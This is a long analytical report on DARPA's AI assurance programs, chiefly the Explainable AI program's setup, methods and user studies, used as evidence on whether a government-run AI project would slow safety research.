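# DARPA's AI assurance programs as evidence on state-run safety research

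## How DARPA runs research and why its record bears on state-run AI safety

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the US defense department. President Eisenhower founded it in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and its mission is still to create and prevent technological surprise. The agency's own account, *Innovation at DARPA* (DARPA, 2016), lists the internet, stealth aircraft and miniature GPS receivers among the technologies it helped bring about. In 2015 DARPA began planning a program to make artificial intelligence explainable, and funded work on it started in 2017. Later programs aimed to make AI hard to deceive and verifiably safe. The best-documented programs are Explainable AI, Assured Autonomy and GARD. In 2026 DARPA opened another effort, AI Forge, with the National Science Foundation (NSF).

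DARPA's AI assurance programs are evidence on a question that has become practical: if a government took over the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), would bureaucracy slow safety research as much as it slowed capabilities research?

The United States has not fully nationalized its AI laboratories, but the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes the country as on a path of "soft nationalization". It counts among the early steps the 2023 executive order that required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. Cheng and Katzke had used the same phrase in *Soft Nationalization* (2024). They expected Washington to add controls one after another and to take over the laboratories outright only as a last resort. There are also designs for a state project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI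 Project* (2025) proposes seven safety features for a scenario in which the US government directly controls the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* would move only the riskiest training runs into secured, government-owned data centers and let ordinary commercial work continue.

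### Would bureaucracy slow safety work too?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single US-led project with several competing ones. A merged project could move faster by pooling everyone's computing power, but more bureaucracy, less innovation and possible Chinese obstruction, such as a blockade of Taiwan, could slow it down. The paper does not settle which effect would be larger, and it treats bureaucracy mainly as a threat to the American lead over China.

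John Wentworth, who writes on AI alignment, commented on *Should there be just one western AGI project?* that the essay had missed the most important consideration, which was that centralization would "likely massively slow down capabilities progress". For anyone who believes safety research needs more time, that slowdown would be an argument for a government takeover. Tom Davidson, one of the essay's authors, called the position reasonable but disagreed. He opposed bureaucracy that slows work and lowers competence in a "non-targeted way", because he expected competent work on reducing risk to matter during the transition to advanced AI.

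The disagreement is over the word "non-targeted". Suppose red tape halves the speed of all research inside the project. A dangerous capability then takes twice as long to arrive, but by that date the project's safety researchers will have done the same amount of work as they would have without the red tape. The delay does give legislators and outside researchers more time. Unless the project deliberately pauses, the slowdown helps its own safety work only if it largely spares that work.

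There are reasons to expect the opposite. Officials have to judge which lines of research deserve money, and AI safety specialists themselves disagree about that. The Federation of American Scientists wants more federal research on AI assurance, which is evidence that justifies confidence that a system will behave safely and correctly in its intended use. But it warns that traditional bureaucratic processes could leave federal efforts permanently behind.

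Historical analogies have not settled whether centralization slows research. One participant in the discussion asked whether it had slowed the US nuclear program. Another replied that the Manhattan Project clearly sped up work on the bomb, since almost nobody in the West had been working on one before, but that centralization had slowed fusion energy. In the 1960s, on this account, many groups were learning quickly from different fusion devices, then advocates of one large design, the tokamak, won most of the government money and progress became very slow. Others disputed this history, arguing that magnets, materials and electronics were not good enough in the 1960s, so centralization may have been a result of the difficulty and not its cause. Both examples concern how fast something gets built, not how a state project treats the people responsible for making it safe. Those people do, however,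 face a danger described in the fusion account, that one faction captures the budget and alternatives go untested.

People who doubt that governments can pick promising research tend to make an exception for DARPA, because it starts many projects and is willing to end them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), DARPA officials say that the agency's small size and flat structure let it avoid the internal rules that slow other federal agencies.

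*Serving as a DARPA PM* (Fisher 2021) describes HACMS, a DARPA program close to safety research that aimed to build software attackers could not break into. Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist at Tufts University, designed the program. It relied on formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification. Conventional wisdom held that these methods worked only on toy problems, but DARPA spent $80 million on them over four and a half years. In 2017 a professional team of attackers started with full control of one compartment of a Boeing helicopter's mission computer. They tried and failed to break out of it while the helicopter was in the air with two test pilots on board. Fisher was writing to recruit new program managers, so hers is an advocate's account, but the test had a clear outcome. However, HACMS dealt with software that lends itself to proof, and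 it is harder to prove things about a system that has learned its behavior from data.

One objection is that DARPA is an exception, so its record is weak evidence of what an ordinary government project would do. Richard Van Atta, a defense policy analyst, called DARPA "a special, unique institution" in 2007, when he testified at a House of Representatives hearing on whether to create a similar agency for energy. He said it differed in its ability to reinvent itself and to avoid becoming wedded to the last problem it had tried to solve. DARPA itself has claimed to be "unusual and possibly unique" in staying inventive for so long. The law partly supports the objection, since Congress has given the agency hiring and contracting powers that most of the government lacks. But some of those powers have spread to the rest of the defense department, and both the intelligence services and the Department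 of Energy now have agencies that copy the model. Later sections discuss how well those agencies work.

### The DARPA model, step by step

DARPA reports a budget of $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026, and the President has requested $5.039 billion for 2027, about 17 percent more. Few people direct this money. The Congressional Research Service counted 100 program managers among somewhat more than 200 government employees in 2021. An archived DARPA page, *Our Research*, gives the same number of managers in 2016 and roughly 250 active programs. If the headcount still holds, the average manager oversees two or three programs and more than $40 million a year.

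DARPA has no laboratories of its own. It pays others, whom it calls performers, to do the research. In fiscal year 2020, companies carried out 62 percent of it, universities 18 percent and government laboratories 11 percent. DARPA's record is therefore evidence about research that the state chooses, funds and steers, but weaker evidence about nationalization, in which the state also employs the researchers and owns the computers.

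A DARPA program manager designs a program, chooses its teams and can redirect its money. According to DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?*, new managers receive a two-year appointment, which the agency may extend to four years. The limit was six years when Fisher wrote, but fixed terms are a long-standing practice, and managers' identity badges used to show when their terms ended. The agency wants people who come to get one thing done and then leave. Many come from universities or companies. Fisher kept her tenure at Tufts by staying on the university's payroll, and DARPA reimbursed Tufts. A 1998 law also lets the agency hire scientists directly, outside the normal civil service rules and at higher pay.

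Applicants must bring an idea for a program, and they must present it as answers to a fixed set of questions. George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, drew them up, and the agency still judges every proposed program by them. In paraphrase, DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* runs as follows:

1. What is the goal, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people do this today, and where does current practice fall short?
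3. What is new about the approach, and why should it succeed?
4. Who cares, and what difference would success make?
5. What are the risks?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. Which midterm and final "exams" will show whether it has worked?

The eighth question is the difficult one for AI safety because a manager has to say, before work begins, how to measure whether an explanation is good or a guarantee is sound.

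After starting the job, the manager refines the idea in conversations with researchers and possible users, then pitches it to a council of the agency's leaders. Fisher describes a thirty-minute presentation followed by thirty minutes of questions, with a decision soon afterwards. She says new managers take between one and six months to win approval for a first program. The director and deputy director make the final decision, which DARPA says is meant to avoid the lowest-common-denominator choices that committees tend to make.

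After approval, the manager writes a broad agency announcement, the public call for proposals. It states the program's goals, schedule and measures, and usually divides the work into technical areas, which DARPA awards separately. One area may be for teams that build defenses, another for the team that builds the system to test them. Government experts help the manager evaluate the proposals. At the NSF, the main US funder of university science, program managers generally inherit existing programs, have to use panels of outside reviewers and choose largely by the panels' rankings. At DARPA, peer review is optional, and the manager is in effect responsible for the choice. As an example of the benefits of this freedom, DARPA says that its experts advised against an engineer's plan to make armored vehicles five times better at surviving roadside bombs, that the agency funded the work anyway,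 and that survivability rose tenfold. DARPA does not report how often it overruled its experts and was wrong.

Contracting is a notorious source of delay in most of the defense department. Since 1989 DARPA has had the power to sign "other transactions", agreements free of most procurement rules. They were meant for companies that would otherwise refuse to work with the government.

A program then runs in phases. The manager visits the teams, reads their reports, brings them together, and measures their progress against milestones he or she set at the start. In many programs, a government evaluator separate from the teams tests the results. At the end of a phase, the manager can keep a team, redirect it or drop it. The manager can also close the whole program if the agency's leaders agree. In 2015 DARPA stopped developing ALASA, a low-cost satellite launcher, after tests showed that its fuel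 was dangerously volatile. The agency also cited the progress commercial companies were making toward cheaper launches, a reason that matters for a field like AI.

Programs last three to five years on average. DARPA's *Commitment to Small Businesses*, an archived notice for contractors, says a program typically ends when its manager leaves, though HACMS continued after Fisher, who ran only its first half. Such handovers must be common under the present terms, since a manager who stays the full four years but spends the first months pitching a program cannot see a four-year program through. New managers feel free to cut work they inherit, which DARPA considers a strength. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service say turnover leads to lost institutional memory and duplicated work.

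The last stage is transition, in which the military, industry or other researchers adopt the results. Program managers are mainly responsible for transition while their programs run, and a support office helps them find adopters. Matt Hepburn, then a program manager for biology, told DARPA that transition could take as much as five or ten years. Biomedical products are slow and expensive to develop, and software should be adopted faster. Even so, a program lasts four years and transition may take several more, which is slow for a technology that changes from one year to the next.

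### Three technical problems

The AI programs DARPA ran this way addressed different weaknesses of machine learning, in which a computer system learns its behavior from examples instead of following rules a programmer has written.

The most general problem is that the resulting models are opaque. A neural network stores what it has learned in millions or billions of numerical weights, and no single weight has a meaning that a person could look up. An analyst whose software flags a vehicle as hostile sees the verdict and perhaps a confidence score, but cannot tell whether the model reacted to the vehicle or to the road beneath it. The Explainable AI program tried to close this gap for users by studying explainability, the ability of a system to give its users an account of its behavior that helps them use it well. Interpretability research instead studies what happens inside a model and why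 that produces the outputs, whether or not a user ever sees the findings.

GARD addressed attempts to deceive AI models, such as adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model get them wrong. Changes to a photograph that no human viewer would notice can make an image classifier mistake one object for another with high confidence, and a printed pattern on a real object can have a similar effect on a camera system. Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal this weakness because they use unaltered inputs.

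Finally, Assured Autonomy dealt with learning-enabled components in machines that can kill people when they fail. To certify an aircraft, engineers write down what each part must do, trace each requirement to the design and the code, and test the result. This process does not work for a learning-enabled component, such as a vision system that finds the runway, because its behavior comes from training data and nobody can write a complete specification of what a runway looks like. Good performance on a thousand test flights also guarantees little about how the system will perform in lighting that did not occur on those flights.

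DARPA framed all three problems before chatbots built on large language models were widely used. The teams worked mostly with image classifiers, control systems and game-playing agents.

### Four tests of the record

The question of whether state-run safety research can keep up is too broad to ask about any one program, so the following sections cover four narrower questions about each.

The starting delay is the time from the decision or the public call for research to the start of funded work. Bureaucratic friction should be most visible during this delay, in approvals, proposal reviews and contracts. The delay is also fairly easy to date from public documents.

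On paper, a DARPA manager has more freedom to change a program's course than almost any other official who funds science. The evidence that a program can change course is that its manager has used this freedom, for example by ending a team's funding, moving money to a better idea, or rewriting a goal because the field had changed. A program that reaches every milestone in its original announcement may have been well planned, but its manager may also have failed to notice that the problem had changed.

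Do the results stay relevant? A correct finding can concern a kind of model that hardly anyone uses by the time the finding is published. Methods for measuring a problem may well outlast particular solutions to it, so the question needs a separate answer for each.

Adoption is the hardest of the four to establish, because military users seldom publish what they do and managers leave the agency at about the time when evidence of adoption would begin to emerge. Published papers and free software show that performers delivered, but not that anyone uses their work. Stronger evidence would be a military office that changed how it tests a system, a company that built a defense into a product, or researchers outside the program who took up its tools.

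## Setting up the Explainable AI program, 2015–2017

According to XAITK, a toolkit that grew out of the program, DARPA formulated the Explainable AI (XAI) program in 2015. The agency spent about a year surveying researchers and comparing strategies before it asked for proposals.

DARPA's 2016 broad agency announcement, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, attributes the problem partly to AI's success. Early AI programs reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read, so the programs could list their steps as an explanation. But they were expensive to build and broke down in real situations. Machine learning models worked better but were opaque.

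In TechTalks' *Inside DARPA’s effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019), program manager David Gunning recalled an intelligence analyst who was already getting recommendations from algorithms about what to investigate. She had to put her own name on any recommendation she passed on, and she would take the blame for a mistake. Gunning chose to build for users like her, who are not machine-learning experts. He said he was glad to have left developers out because new tools for them were appearing anyway.

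The program's name reflects that choice. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted explanations that work for people and was interested in the psychology behind them. This limits what we can learn about AI safety from the program. DARPA did not design it for experts who want to examine a model's internals, such as safety researchers who suspect the model is hiding something, although some of the program's teams did examine internals.

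### Nine months from call to kickoff

DARPA published the call on August 10, 2016, and briefed prospective bidders the next day. Bidders could send an optional short summary by September 1, and DARPA promised to tell them whether it was interested and, if not, why. Full proposals were due on November 1. The kickoff meeting took place on May 9–11, 2017, according to the schedule in Gunning's briefing *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017).

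The starting delay was therefore 272 days, or about nine months. Researchers had the first twelve weeks to write their proposals, and DARPA spent the remaining six months choosing among them and settling the agreements. DARPA had planned for this delay. It had told bidders to assume a start on May 1, and it kept to that date within about a week. The program started at least sixteen months after the idea arose in 2015, and the teams presented the results of their first formal evaluations only in early 2019, two and a half years after the call.

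DARPA set up the program under favorable conditions. The call allowed "other transactions", which are agreements exempt from most procurement rules, and DARPA expected the teams to do fundamental research that they could publish without restriction. Researchers in Amsterdam, Edinburgh, Toronto and Delhi could take part. A state project working on secret frontier models would first have to get security clearances for its staff, which may take more than nine months.

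### Eleven systems, one theory and an outside examiner

DARPA divided the work into two technical areas. Teams in the first were to build complete explainable systems, each with a model and an interface that presents the explanations to a user. A single team in the second was to study the psychology of explanation. Gunning (2016) told bidders in his briefing, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, that he expected eight to twelve teams in the first area, and DARPA funded eleven. He expected each team to have one lead in machine learning and another in human-computer interaction.

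Every builder worked on one or both of two challenge areas, data analytics and autonomy. In data analytics, a model picks out events of interest in large collections of images, video and text, and an analyst decides which to pursue. In autonomy, a simulated vehicle or robot learns to carry out missions by trial and error, and an operator decides which future missions to trust it with. DARPA chose these areas because they matched two military needs and two main branches of machine learning, classification and reinforcement learning.

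| Lead organization | Approach | Challenge area |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Train a second network to explain the first; build networks from modules with understandable jobs | Both |
| Charles River Analytics | Experiment on a trained model to work out what causes its outputs | Both |
| UCLA | Represent scenes and plans as graphs of parts, causes and goals | Both |
| Oregon State | Help testers examine the decisions of game-playing agents | Autonomy |
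| PARC | Establish shared terms between a simulated drone and its operator | Autonomy |
| Carnegie Mellon | Explain agents that learn by trial and error | Autonomy |
| SRI International | Show the visual evidence behind an answer | Analytics |
| Raytheon BBN | Match parts of a network to concepts | Analytics |
| UT Dallas | Use probabilistic logic in place of deep networks | Analytics |
| Texas A&M | Train a simple model to mimic a deep one | Analytics |
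| Rutgers | Select the examples that best teach a user how a model decides | Analytics |

Universities led seven of the eleven teams, although companies do most of DARPA's research. Gunning's 2017 briefing lists none of the big commercial AI laboratories as leads or partners. The program drew on excellent academic researchers but had no formal tie to the companies that were about to build the most capable models.

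The psychology team came from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. Its first task was to review what philosophers and psychologists knew about explanation and turn it into practical advice for the builders. It also helped define what a good explanation is. In the team's view, an explanation should improve the user's mental model, or working picture of what the system does and where it fails. A better mental model should then lead to better decisions and to trust that matches the system's actual reliability.

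DARPA gave the evaluator's job to the Naval Research Laboratory without inviting bids, and David Aha led the work there. In the first phase, which lasted 18 months, each team tested its system on problems of its own choosing. In the second, which was to last 30 months, the evaluator was to set common problems so that DARPA could compare the teams. This plan was a reasonable answer to the Heilmeier question about midterm and final exams. In 2016 there was no accepted measure of explanation, a problem the call describes as "a research challenge in its own right", so DARPA started the program without a finished evaluation and gave the evaluator 18 months to develop one with the teams.

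DARPA soon relaxed parts of this plan. In both the call and the 2017 briefing, it promised a computational model of explanation, meaning software that would predict how well a given explanation works. The schedule that Gunning and Aha published in 2019 lists a "theoretical model" instead. In January 2019 Gunning still expected to merge the test problems into four or five common ones, but according to the 2019 article, the developers and the evaluator select the second-phase problems. Both changes look like sensible responses to a hard problem, but they also made the program less demanding, because a theory is easier to deliver than a working predictor and teams tested on different problems are harder to rank.

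### Three strategies for explaining a model

In the call, DARPA sketched three strategies that bidders could follow, combine or ignore.

The first, deep explanation, changes or analyzes a deep neural network so that people can interpret its internal features. Researchers at MIT, part of the Raytheon BBN team, had a technique called network dissection for finding which parts of a network respond to which concepts. The researchers feed a trained network images in which people have outlined and named objects, parts and textures. They pick one of the network's units, or artificial neurons, and mark the regions of each image where it responds most strongly. They then compare these regions with the outlined ones. The score for a concept is the area where the marked and outlined regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover. If a unit's strong responses keep coinciding with wheels, the researchers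 label it "wheel".

The team's system could then turn the active units behind a decision into a sentence, such as "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". That explanation may be wrong, because a label records only what a unit responds to, and the network may have reached its answer in some other way. Testing the explanation requires removing the concept and seeing whether the answer changes. Charles River Analytics did roughly this, systematically adding and removing concepts and measuring the effect on the model's output.

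The second strategy was to use interpretable models, which people can read in the first place. One of DARPA's examples was the Bayesian rule list, which Benjamin Letham, Cynthia Rudin and two colleagues had used to predict strokes. A rule list is a chain of if-then statements that the user reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. With invented numbers, it might read:

- If the patient is over 60 and paralyzed on one side, the risk of stroke is 60 percent.
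- Otherwise, if the patient has a disorder of the brain's blood vessels, the risk is 45 percent.
- Otherwise, the risk is 6 percent.

To learn such a list, an algorithm collects conditions that occur often in the data and searches for a good selection and order. The method is called Bayesian because its scoring initially favors short lists with simple rules and ranks a longer one higher only if the data support it strongly enough. The explanation is the model itself, so it cannot misdescribe how the model works. However, the method needs inputs that are meaningful on their own, such as age and diagnosis, unlike the pixels of a photograph.

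Model induction, the remaining strategy, treats the model as a black box and infers an explanation from its behavior. Scientific American illustrated the idea with a picture of a cat, which a programmer cuts up and feeds to a network piece by piece. LIME, a method that Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin had published only months before DARPA's call, works in a similar way. It explains one prediction at a time:

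1. Divide the picture into patches.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random set of patches hidden.
3. Ask the original model for its prediction on every copy.
4. Fit a simple model that predicts those answers from which patches are visible, giving more weight to copies that are close to the original picture.

In mathematical terms, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimizes

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

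where *f* is the original model, π is the weight given to nearby copies, L is the weighted error of *g* in imitating *f*, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Suppose a classifier is 93 percent confident that a picture shows a cat. LIME might find that its score is close to 0.08, plus 0.50 if the ears are visible, 0.30 if the whiskers are and 0.05 if the sofa is. A user can see that the classifier is looking at the animal. If the sofa had the largest weight, the user would have a reason to distrust the classifier even though its answer was correct.

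LIME's main advantage is that it works on almost any model. But it only approximates the model's behavior near one picture, and the same weights may be wrong for the next. Boston University researchers on the Berkeley team developed a related method, RISE, which alters the input and draws a heat map of the regions that affected the model's output.

DARPA was less careful in the call to distinguish true explanations from convincing ones. It suggested that systems might use storytelling to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a model's reasoning. It also cited work in which a second network learns to write explanations for the decisions of a first. In an example from Gunning's briefing, a sentence identifies a downy woodpecker by its black and white body and the red spot on its crown. This describes the bird well, but the first network may have relied on the tree trunk. An explanation that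 misrepresents the network's reasoning would be an annoying source of error for an analyst, but it would defeat the purpose of using explanations to check whether an AI system is safe.

### The assumed trade-off between accuracy and explainability

DARPA designed the program around what it called an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. Its presentations included a chart of learning methods that ranked deep learning highest on performance and lowest on explainability, and decision trees as the easiest to explain but the least accurate. DARPA aimed to make methods more explainable without losing much performance.

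The chart is labeled "notional", meaning that nobody had measured the positions on it. It does not refer to any specific task or way of scoring explainability.

The assumption worked quite well as a guide to spending. DARPA did not know how much accuracy a user should give up for a better explanation, so it paid for methods at several points along the supposed trade-off and left the choice to future developers. Funding a range of methods also hedged against changes in which techniques were popular. Gunning told TechTalks in January 2019 that deep learning was only becoming prominent when the program started but had since become "sort of the only game in town". He worried that the technology would be obsolete four years later, and he counted on the researchers to bring new techniques into the program as they appeared.

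The assumption is doubtful as a general claim about machine learning. Rudin, whose rule lists DARPA had cited, argued in 2019 that the trade-off is often a myth for data with meaningful variables, such as medical or criminal records, where simple models can do about as well as complicated ones. DARPA's chart is much more accurate for images. In 2016 no readable model recognized objects in photographs nearly as well as a deep network, and most of the analytics teams worked with images or video.

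Model induction does not fit the chart, which has no axis for how faithfully an explanation describes the model. LIME, for example, leaves the original model unchanged, so accuracy cannot fall. But its explanation may be less faithful, because a simple account of a complicated model has to leave things out.

The program later produced evidence against a strict trade-off. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, from July 2021, reported on "guided zoom", a Berkeley technique that reuses algorithms from explanation research. It compares the evidence behind an image classifier's decision with the evidence from its training, and can correct the decision if the two do not match. Accuracy rose from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on a set of bird pictures, from 86.9 to 88.3 percent on dogs and from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on aircraft. The gains are modest, and the classifier was still an opaque deep network, but the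 results show that work on explanation can make a model more accurate, which the chart gave no reason to expect.

### The managers and the mix of disciplines

Gunning began his third term at DARPA in December 2015, on loan from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. In the 1990s, according to DARPA's *The AI intermediary* (2018), he managed Command Post of the Future, whose technology the Army later used as its command and control system in Iraq and Afghanistan. From 2003 to 2008 he ran a personalized-assistant program that led to Siri. He had also worked at the Air Force's research laboratories and held senior posts at PARC, Vulcan and the AI company Cycorp.

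With that background, he was able to publish the call within about eight months of arriving. Few governments could staff a safety program with someone who had already brought two of his own programs into wide use, so XAI's timetable probably makes the DARPA model look somewhat better than it is.

Gunning has master's degrees in computer science and in cognitive psychology, and the teams had the same mixture. At Berkeley, the computer-vision researcher Trevor Darrell led a group that included Tom Griffiths, who studies human cognition, and Anca Dragan, who works on how people and robots interact. PARC's team included John Anderson, a psychologist known for a computer model of human thought. Oregon State paired machine-learning researchers with Margaret Burnett, who studies how people use software. Machine-learning groups did not usually hire psychologists to assess whether their output was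 useful, but DARPA could require it as a condition of funding.

Matt Turek took over the program in 2019, when it still had more than a year to run. DARPA's *Dr. Matt Turek* dates his arrival at the agency to July 2018. He came from Kitware, a computer-vision company that was a partner in the Berkeley team, so he knew the field but also had to judge the work of former colleagues. The program probably lost little institutional memory in the handover, since he and Gunning had already worked in the same office for at least six months. Turek became that office's deputy director in 2022. Gunning went on to manage AI research at Meta and, since January 2025, has been a program manager at ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency on the DARPA model.

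## What Explainable AI tested and found, 2017–2021

Once the eleven teams had working systems, they had to run psychological experiments to find out whether their explanations helped anyone. Software can score a classifier's accuracy automatically, but an explanation succeeds only if a person understands it and makes better use of the system.

### How to test an explanation

The Naval Research Laboratory, the program's government evaluator, gave the teams a template for their first experiments. According to Gunning and Aha, it had four conditions:

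- Without explanation: people use the team's explainable system but see only its recommendations or actions.
- With explanation: the same system also explains every recommendation or action.
- Partial explanation: the system leaves out parts of the explanation, which helps to show which parts matter.
- Control: people use a state-of-the-art system that cannot explain itself.

Comparing a group that receives explanations with one that uses the same model without them isolates the explanations' effect. Comparison with the control condition tests the whole design, including any accuracy the developers gave up to make the model explainable. People use AI in all four of the template's conditions, so the results cannot show whether they would have done better without it.

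The teams could measure several outcomes. Satisfaction is how clear and useful participants rate an explanation to be. Experimenters often test a participant's mental model, or understanding of the system, by asking what the system will do in a new case. Task performance is how well people do the job the system supports. Appropriate trust means relying on the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

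An explanation can increase a user's trust and satisfaction while making their decisions less accurate. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, each with two possible answers. A user who always follows it scores 80. A more careful user follows 76 of the 80 correct recommendations, rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones and scores 86. An explanation that only makes the AI more convincing will lower the careful user's score toward 80.

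In a retrospective in the journal *Applied AI Letters*, Gunning, Vorm, Wang and Turek (2021) count three major evaluations, one in the first phase and two in the second. About 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 or so worked unsupervised, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Such platforms supply large samples quickly, but not of the intelligence analysts and drone operators DARPA had in mind. Each study also needed two ethics reviews, first by a local board and then by a defense department office. Privately funded researchers can skip the defense department review.

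### Four treatments in a strategy game

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues at Oregon State University compared four treatments in a simple strategy game they had built for the study. A learning agent controls a tank that sits in the middle of four quadrants and has to attack an object in one of them. The agent tries to get the highest score.

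The agent estimates Q(s, a), the total future score it can expect from action *a* in situation *s*, and picks the action with the highest value. A single number gives no reasons, so the team divided the score into six types, such as points for destroying an enemy fort and penalties for damaging a friendly one. It trained a separate network to predict each type, and the agent added up the predictions:

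Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over the score types *c*

The game's interface could show each part as a "reward bar". In an invented example, attacking a fort might have an expected reward of 120 points for destroying it and -30 for harm to friendly towns, for a total of 90. Attacking a tank might have expected rewards of 70 and -5, for a total of 65. The bars show that the agent prefers the fort despite the greater risk to its own side.

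The other type of explanation was a saliency map, which highlights the objects that most affect the agent's estimates. To draw one, the software changed one property of an object at a time, for example turning an enemy into a friend, and measured how much the estimates changed.

The researchers recruited 124 people at the university who had no training in AI, most of them experienced players of strategy games. Each group saw reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither. In a two-hour session, participants predicted which quadrant the agent would attack in each of 14 decisions. After each prediction, they saw the agent's choice and any explanation their group received. At the end they described in writing how the agent made decisions, and the researchers graded the descriptions.

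People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). The difference between everyone who saw reward bars and everyone who did not was also significant (p = 0.012), but the evidence for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

The result most relevant to AI safety involved a flaw in the agent. During training, it sometimes acted at random and hit its own side. After training, it no longer acted at random, but its estimates still included penalties for such accidents. Its behavior looked sensible because it attacked its own side only when it had no other option. Eight participants noticed the problem, all of them among the roughly sixty who had seen reward bars. An explanation can therefore reveal a fault that is not apparent from behavior, though most people who saw the bars missed it.

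The prediction results were much less encouraging. Participants did not improve during the session. When the agent made a counterintuitive choice, every group scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing. At three other decisions, people with both explanations predicted worst and people with none predicted best. The group with both explanations also hit the time limit 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

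*From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes how the result changed the team's plans. They built a new agent that plans ahead with an explicit model of the game, so that users could inspect the futures it had considered. In a study of 22 people, those who saw these plans made 48 comments that used the explanations to discuss the agent's reasoning, while those who did not see them made 20.

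The team next gave users a procedure for working with the explanations, which brought a clearer gain than the choice among explanations had. The researchers adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s to help units learn from exercises. Participants wrote down what they thought should happen in the next rounds, watched those rounds, and then described what had happened and why. In a controlled comparison, people who followed this procedure reported 13.2 problems on average, while people who had the same explanations without it reported 6.3. Those who followed it also found more of the agent's ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct.

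There may have been no winner in 2019 partly because the measure was too coarse. *Loss in Value* (Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, 2025) argued against scoring predictions as simply right or wrong. If an agent rates two moves almost equally, a person who predicts the runner-up has understood it quite well. The paper instead measured the difference between the agent's rating of its own move and its rating of the predicted one. In a study with 69 participants and 17 predictions, right-or-wrong scoring revealed a noticeable difference between two versions of an explanation on only one prediction, while the finer measure revealed differences on six. The finer measure also revealed a problem with a popular feature that listed the agent's five best moves, which was that people relied too much on the old list when the game changed course.

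### Radiologists and readers of fake news

The Rutgers team treated explanation as teaching. Its method, Bayesian Teaching, looks for examples that would lead a learner to the same conclusion as the AI. In Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, the conclusion is whether a chest X-ray shows a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The method ranks possible sets of examples by

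P_T(D | Θ) ∝ P_L(Θ | D) × P_T(D)

where Θ is the AI's conclusion, D is a set of examples, P_L(Θ | D) is the probability that a learner who sees D will reach that conclusion, and P_T(D) is an advance preference for certain sets. The researchers allowed only sets with one correct positive, one correct negative, one false alarm and one missed case. A program played the learner. It went through 10,000 random sets, and the researchers used one from which it reached the AI's verdict almost with certainty. Users also saw heat maps of the regions that the AI considered suspicious.

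Seven radiology residents and a medical student took part. For each of eight X-rays, they made their own diagnosis, studied the examples and predicted the AI's diagnosis. The AI was wrong on half the X-rays by design, so someone who diagnosed every X-ray correctly and assumed the AI agreed would have made four correct predictions. The participants averaged six. In a separate task, they were more likely to certify the AI for use on similar images when its diagnosis was correct.

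Folke and colleagues concluded that the explanations had produced appropriate trust, but this is hard to establish because every participant saw explanations. Radiologists can read X-rays, so they may have recognized the AI's mistakes on their own. Participants also saw an AI error in half of the cases, while the model was normally about 90 percent accurate. Doctors who see an error in only one case in ten may be less alert.

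The Texas A&M team had a stronger design and a less favorable result. In *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked ordinary users to share true stories and report false ones. One group worked without AI, a control that DARPA's template did not require. Another saw the verdicts of a detector that was right about 74 percent of the time. Three more groups also saw explanations, which highlighted influential words, showed how much each related article and its source contributed to the verdict, or did both. The explanations did not improve performance on the task, but they helped people understand the detector and adjust their trust to its limitations.

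Gunning and Aha report better results from SRI International's early studies, in which explanations substantially improved people's performance on tasks involving questions about images.

### From common tests to a score for study designs

DARPA dropped the common test problems it had planned for the second phase. According to the retrospective, it "quickly became clear" that a variety of approaches and problems would be more valuable, but twenty months into the program Gunning still expected a few common problems.

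DARPA also gave up on the promised computational model of explanation, which the managers call "a bridge too far". The psychology team instead delivered descriptive models of how an explanation changes a user's understanding and where researchers can measure the effect. Oregon State found that the same explanations helped at one decision and hurt at another within a single game, which suggests why it is hard to predict whether an explanation will work. As a result, every new kind of explanation still needs its own experiment on people, which takes much longer than an automatic test.

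For the final year, an evaluation team led by Eric Vorm of the Naval Research Laboratory developed an explanation scoring system. It scored the design of user studies, not the explanations themselves. Evaluators checked, among other things, whether the task and participants were suitable, whether the study had a proper hypothesis and whether the researchers analyzed the data correctly. A study could score highly even if it found that an explanation was useless. DARPA could therefore use the scores to judge which results to believe, but not which of the eleven approaches worked best.

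The psychology team wrote a separate guide for comparing the systems themselves. *Scorecard for Self-Explaining Capabilities of AI Systems* (Klein, Hoffman and Mueller, 2021) proposed a way to appraise how well a system supports its users' understanding. The report is dated November 2021, about six months after the program's scheduled end, which was late for a shared standard for comparison.

Dropping the common problems was probably right. A method that picks instructive X-rays has no obvious use in a strategy game, and a ranking on shared problems would have favored teams whose methods happened to suit those problems. The scoring system also addressed a weakness, since many computer scientists had never designed an experiment on people.

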